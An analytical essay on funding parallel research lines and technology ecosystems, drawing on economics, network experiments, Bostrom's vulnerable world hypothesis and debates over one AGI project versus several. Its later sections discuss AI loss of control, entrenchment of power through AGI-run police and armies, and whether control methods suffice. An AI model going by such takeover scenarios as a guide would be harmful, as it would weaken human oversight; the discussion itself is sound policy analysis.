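NIST began its search for new cryptography with 69 entries and has kept only a few. Anyone who funds several designs at once has to decide when another is no longer worth its cost. The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and published his analysis in 1961. An earlier version, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), concluded that parallel work is most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

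How much developers learn from the early stages also matters. Suppose a new aircraft will cost between $800 million and $1,200 million depending on its design, and building a $10 million prototype shows how much a design will cost. With one prototype, the average total is $1,010 million. With five prototypes of different designs, the buyer can choose the cheapest and pays $917 million on average, including the prototypes. Ten would bring the average back up to $936 million. If each prototype cost $100 million, the buyer would do best to build just one.

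Sometimes the difficulty is getting any design to work at all. The middle column of the table gives the chance that at least one line of research succeeds if each has a 20% chance and the lines are independent.

| Parallel lines | Independent lines | Lines that rely on one uncertain idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

Each new line adds less to the chance of success than the one before, and the tenth adds under 3 percentage points. If success is worth $100 million and each line costs $5 million, seven lines are worth funding. At $1 million each, 14 are. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that the best number of trials also falls as the cost of each rises when projects differ mainly in the value of their results, with a few worth far more than the rest.

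In the right-hand column, all the lines depend on the same idea, which has a 50% chance of being correct. If it is correct, each line has a 40% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. A single line still has a 20% chance, but ten together are only about as likely to produce a success as three independent ones. At $5 million a line, only three are worth having. For a buyer who already has those three, a fourth line of the same kind would raise the chance of at least one success by about 4 percentage points, and an independent line would raise it by about 12.

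Independent lines may be hard to find. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that the problems and the possible ways of attacking them are often public knowledge, so separate laboratories can easily pick the same approach. Countries may resemble one another too. Gul (2026), in *The Innovation Blindspot*, argues that the United States and China use much the same market-driven system of innovation, though with different intensity, and finds more of a contrast in Singapore, where a government agency employs over a thousand developers.

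### Why firms neglect the alternatives

Private firms may neglect lines of research whose benefits to society would exceed their cost. In Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), a scientist divides a fixed amount of time between the technology people use now and an alternative they may switch to later. Improving the current technology earns money at once, while improving the alternative earns nothing until people switch, and by then somebody else may have built a better version on it without owing the scientist anything.

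Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose there is an even chance of a switch, each improvement raises quality by 20%, and the chance of success is the square root of the share of time spent. If nobody else could build on the work, the scientist and a planner who cared about the total benefit to society would both put 10% of the time into the alternative. If others overtook 80% of improvements before the switch, the scientist would put in under 1%, but the planner would put in 12%, because society keeps the benefit of whatever others build on the scientist's work.

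The scientist in this model looks ahead, as Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owners of better designs to do, but invests too little because others would profit from later improvements. Royalties on every later improvement would solve this, but Acemoglu notes that under such a patent system anyone working on lasers would have to pay Heisenberg, Einstein and Bohr.

Kortum (2012) sums up the problem in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* by asking why people did not yet have better electric cars. Until the 2000s, carmakers put almost all their research into petrol vehicles, although many people expected a large market for alternatives. This fits Acemoglu's model, but he concedes that nobody knows what return the neglected research would have brought. The model also predicts too little diversity only if a switch to an alternative is likely enough.

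In the model, a partial remedy is to have researchers with different beliefs and preferences. Someone who is unusually optimistic about the alternative, or who enjoys working on it, will pursue it even when it pays badly. Governments could get a similar effect by funding work on designs that have no market yet.

### When shared results end a search

Even when several lines are funded, the people working on them may all give up on the same one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his example, four doctors compare a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they know. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so the last two try it. It is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which are one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better.

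If the doctors share these results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tries the treatment again, so nobody finds out that it was better. If the most optimistic doctor had not heard about the other trial, that doctor's estimate would have been about 56%, high enough to justify trying the treatment again. Two such unlucky results would occur 16% of the time.

Zollman then simulated groups of researchers facing this kind of choice, 10,000 times for each arrangement. Researchers arranged in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better option more often than researchers who saw everyone's, but took much longer. Among groups of six, four of the five most reliable networks would have split in two if any one link had been removed.

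This advantage is real but holds only in a narrow range of conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that Zollman compared two options with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Each simulated researcher ran 1,000 trials a round, so the typical random error was about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the difference between the options. When they raised the better rate to 51% in groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points, and at 52.5% and above it disappeared. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the ring always found the better option and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

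Young technologies may be closer to Zollman's hard case than these figures suggest, because early tests are often a poor guide to how good a design will eventually become. Instead of withholding data in hard cases, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that a few stubborn researchers keep working on the less promising option, or that the whole group demand more evidence before abandoning any option. They found much stronger support for Zollman's point that a group needs to hold different opinions for a while, and researchers can disagree even when they see all the results.

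### Copying and collaborating

Research on harder searches produced a similar dispute. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people looking for good solutions on a "rugged landscape", in which each position is a possible design and its height is the design's quality. A person who only walks uphill can get stuck on a low peak. People copied the best design among their contacts if it beat their own, and otherwise tried small changes. Groups where everyone could see everyone else's design improved quickly and then got stuck on the same one, while sparsely connected groups did better in the long run.

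Mason and Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding spot. Each group was connected by one of eight networks. Groups whose networks spread information faster scored higher, and their members explored more.

Both results can hold for the same task. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated 100 people and changed only how they learned from one another. Sparse networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, and dense networks did better when people copied the most common solution among a few contacts. Mason and Watts's players seem to have learned in roughly the second way, since they were much more likely to adopt a solution that two or three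 of their contacts shared. Following the majority slows the spread of an early leader, which gives the group more time to explore other solutions.

In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated people who could copy a contact's solution or collaborate by asking contacts with other skills what they would try next from the asker's position. On a rugged landscape, the best solution found by groups that only copied was worse than the best found by the same people working alone. People who mostly copied did better in a line, where each had at most two contacts, whereas those who mostly collaborated did better when everyone could talk to everyone. Some copying was useful, because without it the average member never benefited from the best member's discovery.

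Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which real data scientists adopted only solutions better than their own. Groups with slower networks consistently found better solutions, as one would expect when contact means copying. The effects may not be large, however. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, found that teams with more interaction were better at refining their work and teams with less were better at innovating, but called these effects modest.

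For technology ecosystems, the difference between copying and collaborating may matter more than the amount of contact. Soviet planners copied IBM's architecture, which gradually ended most of their own designs. Soviet engineers who read American papers and then chose other word lengths were doing something closer to collaboration, and reading the papers did little to reduce the variety of their designs.

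### Pairs that meet late

The best experimental evidence for partial contact comes from Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and gave each student 72 attempts to make the best remedy for a virtual virus. Each remedy combined three ingredients, starting from a set of six. Two of the 56 possible mixtures produced a new ingredient, and each new ingredient opened a separate path to better ones. After three steps along a path, a player could go further only by combining its third new ingredient with the third from the other path.

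In half the groups, players saw everyone's results after every attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, a player occasionally joined another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient of path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
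| The third ingredient of path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them. The fully connected groups scored better early on but stopped improving after 35 attempts on average, about halfway through. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts in almost 70% of cases, and switching to the other path then looked like a step backwards. This is a small-scale version of Arthur's lock-in, except that the players were copying a good result instead of joining a crowd. The experiment was small, but if the arrangement had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of all seven successes coming from groups split into pairs.

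Five of the groups of pairs failed. In three of them, all three pairs took the same path. If each pair is equally likely to take either path, this should happen a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve. With five pairs it would happen about 6% of the time. The other two groups explored both paths, but the pairs met too soon, and those with worse remedies switched to the path with better ones before anyone had finished the other.

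The experiment favoured isolation in three ways. Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best remedies needed both paths, whereas Mason and Watts's players could jump to any spot on their map. Derex and Boyd's players could also learn a recipe perfectly by clicking on it, so small groups never forgot anything. And they could not talk, so a connected group could not agree to have half its members try path B. Research teams can make such agreements, and might get much of the benefit of isolation without cutting anyone off.

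Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, removed the advantage of perfect learning by simulating 600 people who copy others with errors. These people sometimes invent an improvement, and they visit another group 1% of the time. More complex items are harder to copy correctly, so a small group tends to lose them. To improve an item of complexity *C*, a person must already know at least *Cʳ* different items, where *r* sets how much invention depends on variety. For an item of complexity 5, that means 5 items if *r* is 1, about 8 if *r* is 1.3 and 13 if it is 1.6.

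When variety did not matter (*r* = 1), a single group of 600 reached the greatest complexity. With *r* = 1.3, five groups of 120 did best, and with *r* = 1.6, ten groups of 60. Sixty groups of ten always did badly because they could not hold on to what they invented. More frequent visits also reduced complexity because they made the groups alike. The model cannot show how much real inventions depend on variety, but if they do, a few fairly large groups are better than either one group or many small ones.

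Some human societies have roughly this structure. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa, live in camps that have some contact with each other. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study which found that the BaYaka used 32 medicinal plants, though no one person knew them all. Derex and colleagues suggest that Europe's political divisions may have similarly helped its industrial development, because ideas spread between states that could not conquer one another. They add that many other causes probably contributed.

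### What isolated people lose

Tasmania is the usual example of the danger of too little contact. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia some 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had simpler tools than mainland Australians. They had no bone tools and did not eat scaly fish, although archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older Tasmanian sites.

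In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had been too small to keep its skills. In his model, each generation tries to imitate its most skilled member. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount *α*, but copies vary by an amount *β*, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who does better than the teacher. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

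−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill therefore grows only if *N* is larger than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). A craft with *α*/*β* = 7 needs about 620 learners, and a harder one with *α*/*β* = 9 needs about 4,550. An isolated population of 4,000 would keep the first craft and slowly lose the second. With regular contact with the mainland, the same population could keep both.

Many archaeologists doubt that this is what happened. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and other animals gave them more energy for the same effort. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the risk in their environment than on population size. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded that the archaeological record does not support explanations based on population size. Derex and colleagues call the wider evidence on population and technology mixed,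 and *Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes the relationship as strongly debated.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer argued that a larger connected population has more inventors, and that everybody in it can use what each of them invents. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several land masses, creating a rough natural experiment. By 1500, the Old World had nearly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out.

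The order fits Kremer's theory, but a comparison of five places can't rule out many other explanations. The places also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. Tasmania was probably at least about as densely populated as Australia, contrary to the theory's prediction. Australia was not entirely cut off, since people brought dingoes there by sea thousands of years after the land bridge to New Guinea flooded.

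Written designs and source code make a modern ecosystem less likely to lose technical knowledge, but they preserve practical skills less well. People learn much of what it takes to run a chip factory by working in one, and a small industry may have few such people. The more certain disadvantage of isolation today is that a separate ecosystem does not get what others invent. The Soviet Union, for example, was short of software even though its programmers had not lost any knowledge.

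### What to share and what to keep apart

The choice is therefore more about what should pass between two ecosystems than about whether they should be in contact. The evidence favours roughly the following arrangement.

| What passes between the lines | Best policy | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results | Share at once | Everyone abandons the same idea after a few bad results |
| Standards for exchanging data | Share, and keep them short | A mistake in the standard reaches everybody |
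| Warnings of flaws | Share privately, then publicly | Attackers learn about a flaw before users repair it |
| Finished programs and chip designs | Keep apart | Several teams pay for the same work |
| Compilers and other tools | Keep apart where affordable | The smaller ecosystem has worse tools |
| Early design choices | Keep apart until each line has results | The lines choose the same design anyway |

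Scientific results are the hardest case, because Zollman's doctors went wrong by sharing them. Sharing did harm mainly because each doctor was free to stop as soon as the evidence turned slightly against the treatment. If a funder had committed one of them to ten more trials, they could all have read each other's results without harm. Independent budgets and decisions can provide much of the protection that people expect from secrecy.

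Warnings are valuable because separate designs often have related flaws. The makers of every major program for looking up domain names needed to know about the KeyTrap attack, although each had written its own code. A warning that describes the failure lets another team check its program without copying anyone's repair. If everyone installs the same repair, they also share any mistake in it.

Keeping the tools for parallel lines separate is expensive, and many teams will not manage it. Two processors designed by different companies may still depend on the same compiler, and a fault in it could affect both.

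The timing of contact matters most for early design choices. The pairs in Montpellier gained from meeting after each had something of its own to offer, and two of the groups did worse when a pair dropped its path too soon. A funder could keep teams from seeing one another's designs until a set date or level of performance. A team cannot forget a successful design it has seen, so starting apart and sharing designs later is much easier than the reverse.

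Nelson's condition about cheap prototypes suggests running parallel lines at the design stage, because a new kind of chip costs tens of millions of dollars to develop, while the factories that make the most advanced ones cost billions. AI coding agents are also making software prototypes cheaper, though prototypes written by the same model may share mistakes. A government could therefore pay several teams to design processors and compilers in different ways, and test them before deciding which to manufacture. To protect against a common flaw as well as find a better design, it would have to keep at least two in production after it knew which was best, and pay for the less efficient one every year.

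## Would several technology trees make the long-term future safer?

Having several technology trees makes some disasters less likely and others more likely. When one of two software suppliers fails, the other's customers carry on. The world would be left without working computers only if every line of technology failed, which is much less likely when there are several. But having more lines makes it more likely that at least one goes wrong, and some failures also harm people who rely on other lines. If a laboratory released an engineered virus that travelled around the world, people in countries with completely different technology would catch it too.

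The table uses invented numbers to show how far the two risks can diverge. Each line has a 5% chance of failing during some period. In the last column, that 5% includes a 2% chance of an event that makes all three lines fail together, such as an attack on a method they share.

| Chance during the period | One line | Three independent lines | Three lines with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line fails | 5% | 0.0125% | 2.0% |
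| At least one line fails | 5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |

If each technology line has a 5% chance of failing, replacing a single line with three independent ones makes total failure 400 times less likely, but makes at least one failure almost three times as likely. To bring the chance of at least one failure back to 5%, each line's chance of failing would have to fall to about 1.7%. A weakness shared by all three lines removes a much larger share of the benefit than of the harm.

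### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than caution.

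Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. The American government might have closed the physics departments, but the physicists it shut out would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason and told others. Even if nobody in the United States had revealed the secret, scientists in other countries would have discovered it independently, and each discovery would have given it another way to spread. Some people would then have used the bomb out of hatred, for money or just to see what happened.

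Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, the police cannot reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

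Bostrom describes four ways a technology could bring this about. He does not discuss parallel technology trees, so the last column of the table is an inference from his argument.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Likely effect of more trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1: A few people can do vast harm | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials | More places where someone could discover it and let it out |
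| 2a: Powerful states gain from doing vast harm | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | More worry about what a rival has secretly developed |
| 2b: Many small harms add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Little, unless separation makes treaties harder to agree |
| 0: An accident that nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More groups that might run the experiment |

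Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. People have invented many technologies, and none has destroyed civilization. This is some evidence that technologies which would do so by default are rare, but it is a poor guide to technologies far more powerful than any people have had.

His general remedies are much more effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, and much stronger global governance. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks, but warns readers not to conclude that they are small. One drawback matters for parallel trees because an authority strong enough to stop every other line from going wrong would itself be a single line, and nobody could stop it if it went wrong.

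### Why the order of discoveries matters

Bostrom (2009) had already argued in *The Future of Humanity* that every important capability should eventually be developed if research continues, a claim he calls the technological completion conjecture. He reasoned that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. If he is right, parallel trees change the order and dates of discoveries more than which discoveries are eventually made, and a single line would eventually draw the black ball too. If each line had a 5% chance per decade of drawing it, a single line would take 200 years on average, and three independent lines about 70.

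Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be so difficult that no amount of work would ever achieve it, or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do. Parallel trees would make no difference in the first case, but in the second they might produce a technology that a single tree never would. The evidence on repeated discovery is consistent with the second case, since it suggests that a rerun of history could lose many ideas that looked unimportant at first.

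Even if the final list of technologies is fixed, people would much rather have a vaccine before someone makes the virus than afterwards. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom therefore recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper or smaller process would help more countries build bombs, and the benefit to nuclear power would be too small to make up for this. He would encourage better ways of spotting disease outbreaks. Delay can also be useful if societies are gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions.

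Whether parallel trees improve the order of discovery depends on what they share. Suppose three countries will each discover a dangerous virus and a vaccine against it, the six discoveries are equally likely to come in any order, and any country that discovers the virus lets it out. If the countries share their vaccines, everyone is safe when the first discovery is a vaccine. The probability of this is 50%, the same as for a single country working alone. If they do not share, everyone is safe only when all three vaccines come before any country discovers the virus. This happens in one of the 20 possible orders of three vaccines and three viruses, so the probability is 5%.

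These assumptions are extreme, but they show why sharing protective discoveries matters much more when there are several lines. In this example, three lines are no more dangerous than one if they share their vaccines immediately.

### Can today's choices have lasting effects?

Perhaps none of this matters in the very long run, because later events will wash out the effects of anything people do now. The philosopher William MacAskill answers this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.) He sets three conditions that an effect must meet to matter in the very long run:

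1. It could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently.
2. It should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's remaining life, even if that is very long.
3. It should predictably make the distant future better or worse.

Most technology choices that people call path-dependent fail this test. IBM's 8-bit byte has lasted more than sixty years, but nobody can say that it will make the distant future better or worse. A choice about who controls the most powerful technology might meet all three conditions.

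The objection relies on the fact that hardly anything in the past stayed fixed for long. MacAskill replies that past change had particular causes, which could disappear. Rulers died and could not choose their successors' values, and new inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign enemies upset their plans. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work humans can, would speed up the arrival of technologies that remove these causes. A government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and put it in charge of robot police and soldiers. It could store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally use the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. A government that dominated the world would also have no foreign enemies.

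A regime could do all this in stages. If it could make itself secure for 10 years, it could use that time to prepare for the next 20, and then use those 20 to prepare for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where lock-in means that power or values have become entrenched. Whether it works depends on how quickly the regime's risk of losing power falls. If the risk were 10% in every stage, the regime would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but it would eventually lose power. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

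The best long-term argument for keeping several independent powers, each with its own technology, is that competition between countries is one of the main reasons bad regimes have ended, and a single dominant power would face no such competition. But MacAskill points out that if defence became much easier than attack, each power could keep whatever values it started with indefinitely. Several technology trees would then stop one group's values from taking over everything, though they would not ensure that any group improved.

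The argument assumes that an AGI would keep its original goals over enormous lengths of time, which current methods for controlling AI are nowhere near good enough to guarantee. A regime that relied on copies of one AGI for its army, police and courts would also be a monoculture, so one flaw in the original could bring down all of them. MacAskill estimates that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, and that most of that third will come from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This estimate is a personal judgement, but the argument needs only the much weaker claim that permanent entrenchment is likely enough to be worth guarding against.

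### Do fewer cultures mean less correction?

The economist Robin Hanson worries about too much cultural uniformity. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces his reasoning to biology, where he thinks selection between species does more to keep life well adapted than selection within them. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson argues that human groups progressed similarly. They tried different customs, and the groups with bad ones shrank, died out or copied their neighbours.

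Cultural evolution needs many different groups and enough pressure on them to keep up with changing circumstances. Hanson thinks the modern world has lost both. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and then a single elite culture spread across the world. Because of peace, health and wealth, cultures now rarely die. Activists change customs quickly, for reasons largely unrelated to whether the new ones work. If the shared culture adopts a harmful norm, no separate culture is left for comparison. Hanson regards falling birth rates as the clearest example. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years. Isolated groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take centuries to build a new civilisation.

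Parallel technology trees would do little about Hanson's concern, which is with norms about family, status and other matters that people find hard to change alone. He says technology and business practices are changing at record rates, because one firm can try something new without waiting for everyone else. Two countries that used different processors but had the same attitudes to having children would count as one culture for his purposes.

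The link from population to innovation looks like the weakest part of the argument, as *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson uses, calls its results a possibility, not a forecast. Robert Boyd, one of the two researchers behind the Montpellier experiment, says that universities and other specialised institutions have made scientific progress depend much less on the number of people. He adds that extra people make less and less difference in models where complicated skills take longer to learn. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the economic research on the subject. Hanson accepts that cheap AI with human-level abilities could replace the missing people. He doubts that it will arrive in time, but recent progress in AI makes that view seem too pessimistic.

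Wanting stronger selection between cultures also raises a moral problem, because in the past such selection worked partly through famine and conquest. People can instead learn from other societies' successes and mistakes, if some societies are still different enough to learn from.

### One advanced AI project or several?

Some people have proposed that the United States and its allies have a single AGI project instead of competing companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), focusing on racing, security and power.

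Competing companies have a reason to neglect safety because each wants to finish first. A single project would remove most of this pressure, although its teams might still race one another. Competition can also improve safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers by being safer. Governments can regulate the competitors without merging them.

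Pooling all American computing power in one project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. It might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But a big government project could be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by pooling its own computing power, trying harder to steal the project's work, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. One project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them with, but it would also be a more tempting target.

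Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the skill and the motive to expose abuses. It would not have to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also work closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power and make a coup easier. Rules could limit these risks, but they ask what would make the project follow the rules once it was powerful enough to ignore them. They call the overall question very unclear, but tentatively conclude that a single project would probably be worse. They also think that how well the projects are designed and regulated matters more than how many there are.

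A reader commenting on the forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, objected that the paper had left out Bostrom's urn. The reader argued that every project that builds an AGI draws a ball, and that one badly controlled AGI could do more harm than a good one could undo, because destroying things is easier than protecting them. On this view, the safest policy is to draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one before drawing the next.

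One of the paper's authors replied that a single good project might be enough to save everyone. It could find a reliable way to control AGI and share it, or show that the usual methods are dangerous, and regulators could then require the other projects to follow. Suppose that five projects each have an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable method. There is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 1% chance that all five do, compared with a 40% chance of success for a single project with the same ability. So five projects are much better than one if the first to succeed shares its method and the others adopt it in time, but much worse if any project without a reliable method can cause a catastrophe.

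The author thought that the good project would probably matter more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that could destroy the world. The reader was more doubtful, because the leading companies had shared little of the safety research that mattered for their products, and a method of control would be valuable commercial property. A law that required companies to share such methods, or let the government buy them, would reduce that problem and still leave several projects in place.

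Both sides could also favour variety because it makes shared mistakes less likely. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that civilisation has always drawn resilience from having many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. When many organisations hand their decisions to a few similar models, they start to make the same mistakes. Several projects would reduce this danger only if their models made different mistakes, but models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

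Chin and colleagues suggest treating the largest AI companies as regulators treat the most important banks. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have sorted these banks into five groups by their importance to the global financial system, and banks in higher groups must hold more capital. Regulators keep the top group empty to deter any bank from growing into it. A similar rule for AI would make it expensive for one company to become indispensable, without the government having to decide how many companies there should be.

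Countries could also run a project together. Forethought has considered modeling such a project on Intelsat, which a US-led group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought was mainly looking for something safer than a project run by the United States alone. Governments in a joint project could monitor one another, which would make it harder for one of them to seize control. But if the project trained a single system for all its members, any flaw in that system would affect them all.

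### Do rival states make good backups?

The separate technology trees that exist or are emerging today belong mainly to the United States and China, and they offer some protection against a total failure. If a flaw stopped every computer that runs American software, Chinese phones running Huawei's HarmonyOS would still work, and China would still have engineers and factories that could help the world recover. But an American hospital could not switch to Chinese technology that day. China would have to sell it replacements, and the hospital's staff and programs would have to work with them. A backup held by a rival therefore helps civilisation in the long run much more than it helps the people living through the failure.

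The two trees also share a good deal, including Linux and much of their mathematics, so the chance that both fail is much higher than if they were independent.

Rivalry makes the other kind of danger worse. Szilard wanted other physicists to stop publishing work on chain reactions. Bostrom describes the dilemma Szilard would have faced if bombs had been easy to make. Few would have listened unless he explained why, but explaining would have spread the dangerous idea. Rival states have the same problem and trust each other less. A state that warns its rival about a new weapon may teach the rival how to build it, and the rival may suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down.

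Separate software also weakens a government's reason to disclose the flaws it finds. If both sides use a program, a government that finds a flaw in it has some reason to get it repaired, because its own hospitals and banks run the program. If only the rival uses the program, the government can keep the flaw secret and use it in an attack without risk to its own computers. Splitting a shared system in two can therefore leave each side with more unrepaired flaws, even if its software is no worse than the shared system was.

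Rivals may also take risks that neither would take without a competitor. In 1942, scientists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and their calculations showed, correctly, that it would not. But such calculations can be wrong. Scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom asks what the wartime project's leaders would have done if they had found a 1% chance of destroying all life, which only ten more years of study could rule out. They might well have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

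Competitors do sometimes share warnings. Airbus and Boeing compete for the same customers, but public investigators examine accidents to both companies' aircraft and publish what they find. Rival states have also had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Partly because of treaties and other efforts, only nine states had them when Bostrom was writing, more than seventy years after Hiroshima. But nuclear weapons are easier to control because a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is difficult to make and that inspectors can look for, whereas a dangerous program or the design of a virus fits on a memory stick.
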